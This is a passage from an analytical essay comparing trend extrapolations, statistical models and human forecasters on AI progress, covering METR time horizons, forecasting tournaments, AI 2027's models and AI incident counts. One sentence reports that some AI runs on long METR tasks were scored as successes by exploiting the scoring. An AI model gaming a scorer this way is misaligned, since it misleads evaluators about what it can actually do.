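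The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from the tasks in RE-Bench, which are public. Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon of most other models by no more than 5 to 10%. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related worry about 2025, when the best systems had horizons of one to four hours. Only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range, and their topics were public, so a developer could have raised its score without intending to.

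Measurements are least reliable on the longest tasks. When METR revised the task set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate, for example because the system had exploited the scoring. As of October 2026, several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon.

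METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three forecasts for November 2026, from 19 to 93 hours, are above that limit, so the current tasks cannot show which window gave the best forecast. The 80% horizon, with a record of 3.1 hours in May, is still well within the tasks' range and is a better target for a forecast that will be scored. The forecast question should still specify METR's task version and calculation method, because fitting a different but reasonable curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

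## Forecasters and extrapolations on the same AI questions

Epoch's backtest compared curves only with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared people's forecasts with simple extrapolations, in a tournament about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) analyses the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

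The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. They worked through four stages over four months and had incentives to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Their answers became final on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### People against two simple algorithms

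The Forecasting Research Institute ran two algorithms on the same questions its tournament participants answered. One forecast no change, and the other extended the current trend. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants beat neither. The median of the group's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to its top sixth. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

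These comparisons pool all the subjects, and many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple algorithms predict well. On one such question, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Pooling questions can hide a difference between subjects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of the 38 questions are about slow-moving quantities and eight are about AI. On the slow-moving quantities, the no-change forecast has an average error of 0.5 and people have 0.8. On AI, the no-change forecast has 2.0 and people have 1.5. Over all 38 questions, the no-change forecast has the lower average error, 0.82 against 0.95, even though people were more accurate on AI.

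On the real AI questions, people did badly. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
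| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were also surprised. If the Olympiad forecasts are scored as yes-or-no predictions, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts' figures may also come from very few people. On a question about artificial general intelligence, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* counts only five AI experts and 27 to 32 superforecasters.

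A no-change forecast would have missed all four outcomes. Trend extrapolation might have come closer, but the institute's summary does not report the method's accuracy on AI questions separately. It also does not report an average of the trend and the group's median.

### A survey about AI alone

The 421-person survey that Epoch AI reviewed avoids the pooling problem because all its questions were about AI. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch describes the respondents as fairly junior. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so as a group they were more inclined than most to forecast fast progress.

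The table compares the median forecast with a no-change forecast. Where two starting values appear, the one in brackets is the best score after OpenAI announced o3.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.52) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points (9.2) |
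| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points (16.7) |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.93 doublings | 2.69 doublings |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. The no-change forecast was off by 40 points when it started from the original values and by 30 when it started from the later ones. Forecasters therefore clearly beat the no-change forecast on AI capability, but anyone who expected substantial progress would have done so too. On SWE-bench Verified, their advantage almost disappears if the no-change forecast starts from o3's score.

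Respondents to the same survey erred in the opposite direction on a slow-moving question, overestimating the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%, while the median forecast was 2%. The no-change forecast was much better, as on many of the tournament's questions.

Respondents' general beliefs about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected this later. Their scores were slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cotra came third, though a high rank on so few questions is weak evidence of skill. When she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath.

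More than a third of respondents also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained the outcome was between 70% (for Cybench) and 87% (for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench), so respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it. All the ranges for a question were checked against the same single outcome, so a different year could have produced very different percentages.

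### Errors in the starting value

The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than a point, but this was partly luck. The group's median was about 30% below the final score before o3 was announced and about 10% above it afterward. The overall median combined these low and high answers, so its small error does not show that people foresaw the year's progress that precisely.

The starting value, 24% for o3, also came from OpenAI's own evaluation, while Epoch measured the final 40.7%. Epoch's best result for o3 was 18.7%. From that starting point, a forecast of no change would have been off by 22 points instead of 17, and an analyst fitting a trend would have seen more growth.

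For revenue, an outdated starting value accounts for about half of the error. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected growth of 3.4 times, since 16/4.7 ≈ 3.4, and the same growth from the later figure gives

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $22 billion

That is 0.48 doublings too low, compared with 0.93 for the original forecast. The calculation assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a growth factor. Cotra first suspected that she had misread annualised revenue as the year's total, but then realised that she must have multiplied the starting value she was given, so the misreading would have made little difference.

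The rest of the revenue error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year. Cotra had heard elsewhere that AI revenue was growing three- to fourfold annually. Applied to $6.4 billion, that trend gives $19 billion to $26 billion, which is still too low but closer to the outcome than the survey's $16 billion. Averaging the survey with the trend would therefore have been less accurate than using the trend alone.

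The outcomes used to score forecasts can also change. Epoch first recorded 66.3% as the best OSWorld score and later raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a forecaster who expected 60% on the 2024 tasks was scored on a somewhat different test.

### A statistical model for the same benchmarks

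In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts from statistical models for three of the survey's benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Two predict the score directly from either release date or the computing power used in training. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score.

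One of these general measures is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two AI systems' answers and pick the better one. A system rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The other measure, PC-1, is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between systems as possible.

The version they used for their forecasts has two equations:

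Elo = a + b × date
score = L / (1 + e^(−(c + d × Elo)))

The researchers set the ceiling, L, at 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and at 1.67 for RE-Bench. They fitted the straight line only to systems that led the field when they came out, and the S-curve to all the systems in their data.

As with Epoch's mathematics index, steady growth in the general measure produces an S-curve over time, the same shape that comes from fitting scores to dates directly. The extra step lets the analyst estimate the pace of progress from many more systems than the benchmark covers, because nearly every leading system has an Elo rating but few have a score on any particular new benchmark.

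Pimpale and colleagues tested all six methods on 38 language models and six older benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date. Much as in Epoch's backtest, they fitted each method to the earlier groups and forecast the next one. The table shows the typical error for leading models, measured as root mean squared error.

| Route to the score | From computing power | From release date |
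|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 worked best in the backtest, but the researchers chose Elo for their forecasts because more of the newest systems had Elo ratings. Some test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence of how well the methods forecast almost a year ahead. It also included so few leading models that the differences between methods could easily be noise.

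For the new benchmarks, the forecast also depends on elicitation, the effort to find tools and prompts that bring out a system's best performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. With low elicitation, the best systems would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. With high elicitation, they would reach 87% and 66%. For RE-Bench, the researchers had only low-elicitation results, from eight systems, and forecast a score of 0.73.

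They warned that these figures might be too low, because nearly all their data came from systems that had improved mainly through larger training runs, and OpenAI's o1 had just shown that systems could also improve by reasoning for longer. They did not adjust their forecasts for this possible structural break.

### Scoring the model, the survey and their average

Neither team scored the model and the survey together, so the comparison below is a new calculation from their published figures. It uses the high-elicitation forecasts where they exist, because the survey also asked about the best reported scores. It treats the model's January forecast as a forecast for 31 December.

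| Benchmark | Outcome | Model | Survey median | Average | Error of model | Error of survey | Error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 87% | 88% | 87.5% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Cybench | 82% | 66% | 62% | 64% | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| RE-Bench | 1.13 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.915 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.215 |

The model's and the survey's forecasts were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and both too low on the other two benchmarks, so on each benchmark the error of their average is exactly halfway between their individual errors.

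The model was slightly more accurate on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, with an average error of 11 points against 14 for the survey. The survey was more accurate on RE-Bench, with an error of 2 points against 24 for the model, measured as a share of the 1.67 ceiling. Over all three benchmarks, the average error was 15 points for the model, 10 for the survey and 12 for the average of the two forecasts.

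That benchmark is also the least fair comparison. The model used results from systems with little elicitation, and the outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks. The survey may have had an advantage here because its respondents could allow for better tools. Even so, the model's forecast was substantially too low. Its central estimate for reaching a score of 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and the best system had passed 1 by the end of 2025.

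The choice of model version matters as much. If an analyst had used the low-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the average error would have been 27 points for the model, still 14 for the survey, and 17 for the average of the two. With these forecasts, the model (54%) and the survey (88%) do fall on either side of the outcome on SWE-bench Verified, but their average of 71% is still less accurate than the survey alone. Averaging came second with either version, so it would have limited the error of an analyst who picked the wrong version but would not have beaten one who picked the right version.

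Three benchmarks are too few to establish which method is better, even if they were independent. The average gap between the model's error and the survey's is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 8. If the true gap were 5 points and the gap varied from benchmark to benchmark as much as it does here, it would take about 33 independent benchmarks for the gap to be twice its standard error.

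Epoch notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single component explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. A surprisingly good new system could therefore make every forecast too low at once. If the forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.7, three benchmarks would provide about as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

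The model and the survey respondents had different information. The model's forecasts appeared in February 2025, about two months after the first respondents had answered. Even after o3 was announced, some respondents still used 55% as the starting value for SWE-bench Verified, because the survey's organisers took several weeks to update it.

### What could have improved the forecasts

Respondents' explanations suggest where judgement might have helped the model. On Cybench, some did not extrapolate from past scores but thought the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a system that is good at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Both reasons lowered the respondents' forecasts and would not have corrected the model's forecast.

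Pimpale and colleagues' own results suggested a better adjustment. Going from low to high elicitation raised their forecast by 33 percentage points for SWE-bench Verified but only 11 for Cybench, and they thought this was because developers had put far less work into Cybench. An expert who expected developers to do that work during 2025 had a reason to raise the model's 66% forecast for Cybench. Release dates and ratings don't capture this kind of knowledge, though nobody has shown that forecasters would have adjusted by the right amount.

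An expert might have lowered the SWE-bench Verified forecast by setting a maximum score below 100%. The statistical model assumed that a system could eventually solve every problem. Epoch cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems contain errors, and found that the AI models it had tested had together solved 87%. Many survey respondents expected scores to level off at about 90%, but they also expected the best system to reach that level within the year. Epoch does not think faulty problems explain why scores stopped at about 81%, so a maximum that accounted for them would probably have removed only part of the error.

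### The expert panel's early results

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks specialists and superforecasters new questions every month. Two of its forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low, though none is final.

The median expert forecast a best 2026 score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), but GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030. Forecasts varied widely, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

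This failure looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best systems had each solved one, or 7%. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier systems had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no system had solved before.

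Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A system that solves a third of such problems on average would solve between two and eight in a set of 15 about 95% of the time. The question is about the best score, which is likely to have benefited from luck, so forecasters should predict a higher score than they expect from a typical set. A fitted trend would have helped little, because scores of zero and one out of 15 contain almost no information about growth.

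The other is the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon. While the survey was open, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised the record from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. Measured in doublings, about 89% of the growth the experts expected over eight months had happened in 18 days.

Restarting the trend from that record gives a much higher forecast for 31 December, 6.7 hours with a doubling every seven months or 12 hours with a doubling every four. The 6.4 hours forecast in April by extending the faster trend could also turn out to be too low. As with revenue and FrontierMath, a new starting value changed the forecast more than a moderate disagreement about growth would have.

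The panel's longer-range answers suggest that the experts also expected growth to slow sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a system would complete tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. To get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030, the horizon would have to double only about every two and a half to three years, whereas the experts' forecast for 2026 implied a doubling every seven months.

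These medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily held both views. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But the superforecasters' answers imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months over the same period, and a trend that doubles every seven months from the May record reaches eight hours in February 2027. If growth continues near its past rate, averaging the experts' long-range forecast with a trend extrapolation would be more accurate than the experts' forecast alone but less accurate than the extrapolation alone.

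### The missing three-way test

No published study appears to have scored a fitted model, human forecasters and a fixed combination of the two on the same AI questions. The tournament compared people with algorithms, but its published summary doesn't report a combined forecast. The AI Digest survey didn't include a fitted model, and Pimpale and colleagues didn't include human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers systems that pair trained statistical models with language models, but does not test them on questions about AI progress. It also compares these systems with superforecasts last collected in 2024.

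The tournament offers the easiest way to fill the gap because its organisers already have dated forecasts from both groups and outcomes for the AI benchmarks. An analyst could fit a trend to the scores available on 31 October 2022, average it with each group's median and score all three. She would have to choose the type of curve and the weights before looking at the outcomes, which is hard now that everyone knows AI progress was fast. Forecasts for the end of 2026 avoid that problem if analysts publish their models and weights before the results come in.

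## AI forecasting models that contain expert judgement

Past data cannot show when an AI company will be able to replace its programmers with AI. An analyst can extend the trend in METR's time horizon to 2028, but she must still estimate how long a horizon an AI system would need to do the programmers' work, and nobody has yet seen such a system. The AI Futures Project builds its forecasters' own estimates of the required horizon into a model. Armstrong and Collopy favoured combining trend data with judgement in this way, but they reviewed studies with known outcomes, and the project's main milestone has not yet been reached.

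### How the model turns a trend into a date

The project published its first model in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked through the code. The simpler of the model's two methods has four steps:

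1. Start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months.
2. Choose a growth curve. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster chose a month and a half.
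4. Speed up the calendar, because AI will help with AI research. The forecasters set the present speed-up at about 10% and estimated a much larger one for the day the superhuman coder arrives.

The program repeats these steps many times with values drawn from a range around most of the estimates, which produces a distribution of dates.

The table shows how much the second and third steps matter. It leaves out the research speed-up and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. On the constant curve, n doublings take 4.5n months; on the accelerating curve, they take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

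| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80. This difference moves the forecast date by 28 months on the constant curve, but by less than eight months on the accelerating curve. Switching from the constant to the accelerating curve makes the date for Lifland's requirement three years earlier. On the accelerating curve, all future doublings take at most 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 whatever its starting value.

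### The criticism and the reply

Most of titotal's criticism concerned the accelerating curve. The forecasters had given no reason for the 10% figure and no range of uncertainty around it. METR had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter accelerating curves to them. The curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With some freedom to ignore inconvenient data points, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the past data. Their predicted dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

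The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated AI's contribution to algorithmic progress at only 3 to 30%. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes this mismatch largely to a bug in the code, which had moved the median date by nine months. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median under Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, and almost none of either change came from news about AI.

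The project kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which steady exponential growth never reaches. It also argues that very long tasks draw on much the same skills, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. These arguments support a curve that eventually bends upwards, but they do not establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

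In one place, judgement clearly improved on the data. The model's second method began by forecasting when AI systems would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the result implied that scores had almost stopped rising, which titotal did not believe either. By the end of 2025, the best system had scored 1.13, more than twice the ceiling of about 0.5 that Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed to such a fit. But the simulation did not use the forecasters' fitted curve, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. It used Lifland's own range, which ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A reader of the write-up could easily have mistaken his personal estimate for an extrapolation.

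*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model must match past data. The AI 2027 project's position is that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is plausible, but a model with many adjustable parameters can also make an intuition look better supported than it is. Lifland conceded in the discussion that "the level of free parameters is a reason to distrust our forecasts".

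### What moved the medians in April 2026

The project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model around the end of 2025. The new model forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. It projects effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better software. In the first version, the time horizon determined how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

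The April 2026 update moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project lists three reasons for the change: METR's revised tasks, results for three new systems, and faster estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

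The project did not publish how much each change contributed, but a rough calculation is possible for Kokotajlo. Suppose the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, the record that April, and doubles at a constant rate:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 66 months | 48 months |
| 1 year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 24 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months, depending on which change is applied first. The real model includes acceleration, so the split will differ, and the requirement probably matters less. Lifland's forecast supports this, since his median moved by about as much even though the project lists no cut in his requirement.

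The faster doubling time also depends partly on the forecasters' judgement about how much of the recent speed-up would last. Both chose a value close to METR's doubling time since 2023 rather than the much shorter one since 2024.

### Replacing the hardest judgement

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. By August, they had added two better-defined ways to locate that milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Each forecaster then weighted these two versions and the time-horizon version to get an overall forecast.

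They prefer uplift, and a simple form of that version needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19/1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Present uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and that figure would delay the date to spring 2030. The average of 4 from an internal Anthropic survey would bring it forward to autumn 2027. This is still a wide range, but researchers can narrow it by measuring how much AI helps engineers today, whereas nobody can measure the time horizon of a system that doesn't exist.

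Three months later, new evidence of this sort came from METR, which estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts from the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

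The forecasters responded partly by filtering the model, which means running it with the old estimates and keeping only the runs that match the new evidence. This time they forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, a system good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff. The filtered runs gave a median of February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a consistent way to update a model, but when so few runs survive, the result depends on the extremes of the forecasters' original ranges, which they probably chose with the least care.

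The evidence is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the 80% horizon on real research work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If benchmark results are improving faster than useful research work, a forecasting model that uses benchmarks to measure research work will give dates that are too early.

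### Grading a scenario

The project also compares *AI 2027* with events. For each measure, it divides actual progress by the progress in the scenario, then combines the results into a single pace. In its April update, it estimated that real progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, based on the predictions for 2025. By August its estimate was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

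The two grades are not strictly comparable because, after the first, the project dropped some expired predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began to grade the research speed-up separately for public and internal systems. The research speed-up lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The scenario also wrongly predicted some events that a measure of pace doesn't cover, such as China consolidating its AI companies by mid-2026.

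A high grade shows that the forecasters described a coherent path that events have so far roughly followed, which is harder than getting one number right. It is much weaker evidence about their method, because *AI 2027* is a single story and the grade cannot show whether the model's probabilities were right. The story also wasn't meant as a median forecast. Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, but titotal notes that none of the authors held 2027 as their median at publication. They should therefore have expected a grade somewhat below 100%.

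We also can't tell from the grade whether the scenario's judgement made its forecasts more accurate than the trends it started from, because nobody has published a plain trend extrapolation from April 2025 for the same measures. The scenario's boldest prediction, that AI research accelerates because AI does most of it, is about a period after the one graded so far.

### Conditional forecasts

Experts can instead leave the pace of progress open and answer once for each possible pace. A panel might estimate the probability of an event if AI progress is slow, moderate or rapid, and an analyst then weights the answers by the probability of each scenario:

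P(event) = P(event | slow) × P(slow) + P(event | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(event | rapid) × P(rapid)

Suppose the panel's answers for slow, moderate and rapid progress are 10%, 40% and 90%, and these scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The overall forecast is 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.18 = 41%. If new measurements then change the scenario probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%, the forecast rises to 62% without another survey.

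A model fitted to capability data can supply the weights, while experts estimate the consequences, for which there may be no data. The method is useful for harms such as cybercrime, which depend on how capable AI becomes. It also reveals why experts disagree, even when their overall forecasts match. Two people who both answer 41% may have very different views of what rapid progress would lead to, and different weights that happen to offset them.

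Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions because a decision-maker needs to know how an outcome changes under different investment or diplomatic choices. They do not test whether the method improves accuracy, which would be difficult because only one scenario happens and the answers for the others cannot be scored. The scenarios also need definitions that a later reader can check. If "rapid" means a certain time horizon by 2028 and METR's tasks can no longer measure it, none of the panel's answers can be scored.

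The AI Futures Project has moved partway towards this design. Since August, its forecast dates have been conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. Readers who want an unconditional forecast must add their own probability of a slowdown. For example, in November the project's forecasters gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. A reader who starts from 50% and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule this out should forecast 35%.

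### Shared inputs and missing comparisons

A model built from an expert's estimates shares many of the expert's errors, so averaging the two forecasts does little to improve accuracy. In August, Kokotajlo took the model's date for the automated coder and moved it one month earlier because of the *AI 2027* grade. The average of his date and the model's would have been nearly identical to either.

He was also struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue versions gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three versions, and they used the same projection of effective compute. If each version has a typical error of 12 months, their average has a typical error of about 7 months if the errors are independent, and about 11 months if the correlation between them is 0.8. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing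 parameters, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

Asking another expert may not help much if the forecasters already rely on that expert. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift grows drew on the opinion of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the model's estimate and Greenblatt's were both too low. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how many forecasters then revised their dates because of METR's report. Anyone who averages those new dates with the filtered model's output counts the same report several times.

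Conditional forecasts have a similar weakness. Experts who read the same METR charts as the analyst may let the recent trend influence their answers for every scenario, and the analyst then counts that trend a second time when weighting the scenarios.

Forecasters have to publish the model's unadjusted forecast if they want to find out whether their judgement improves it. Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, did this for his final adjustment. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered this to 60% because he thought the model was overconfident. If the automated coder arrives by then, the Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.09 for the model and 0.16 for Halstead. Otherwise, the scores will be 0.49 and 0.36. Lifland's earlier adjustment shows why it is better to wait for the outcome before judging whether an adjustment helped. In 2025,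 he set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028. In August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate, but by November he expected an even more capable system in 2027.

These comparisons test only the last adjustment, because the model's 70% already depends on parameters set by judgement. Every version of the model needs someone's estimate of what an automated coder requires before it can forecast when one will arrive. But for intermediate quantities, such as next year's time horizon, uplift or revenue, the project could publish a second forecast with every parameter set by a fixed rule, such as using METR's doubling time since 2023. An analyst could also check whether the model's extra parameters improve its forecasts by comparing them with those of a simpler model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its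 researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

Cotra's adjustment of the METR trend for the end of 2026 can be tested this way because she published both the trend's value and her own forecast of 24 hours in Planned Obsolescence. On a logarithmic scale, her forecast will be closer than the trend's value if the record time horizon at the end of the year is above about 22 hours. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons that long, so scoring even this simple comparison may require longer tasks.

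## What AI incident counts and rates measure

METR measures time horizons by running its own tests, but nobody can measure the number of AI incidents this way. The recorded number depends on what happened, whether journalists wrote about it, and whether a volunteer or a program added their articles to a database. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. This rise could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, but it could also happen if AI systems became safer while far more people used them.

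### Three factors in one number

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in a year, 30 in every million lead to an incident, and a database records 2% of the incidents. The next year, use triples, the true rate falls by a third and the recorded share rises by half:

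Year 1: 100 million × 30 per million × 2% = 60
Year 2: 300 million × 20 per million × 3% = 180

The count triples even though each conversation has become safer. A regulator might still worry, because the true number of incidents has doubled from 3,000 to 6,000.

Dividing the count by exposure does not correct for a change in the share of incidents recorded. The database holds 0.6 incidents per million conversations in both years, so the recorded rate is flat while the true rate falls by a third. To detect that fall, an analyst also needs the recorded share, which is hard to estimate because it depends on the number of unrecorded incidents.

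### Where the counts come from

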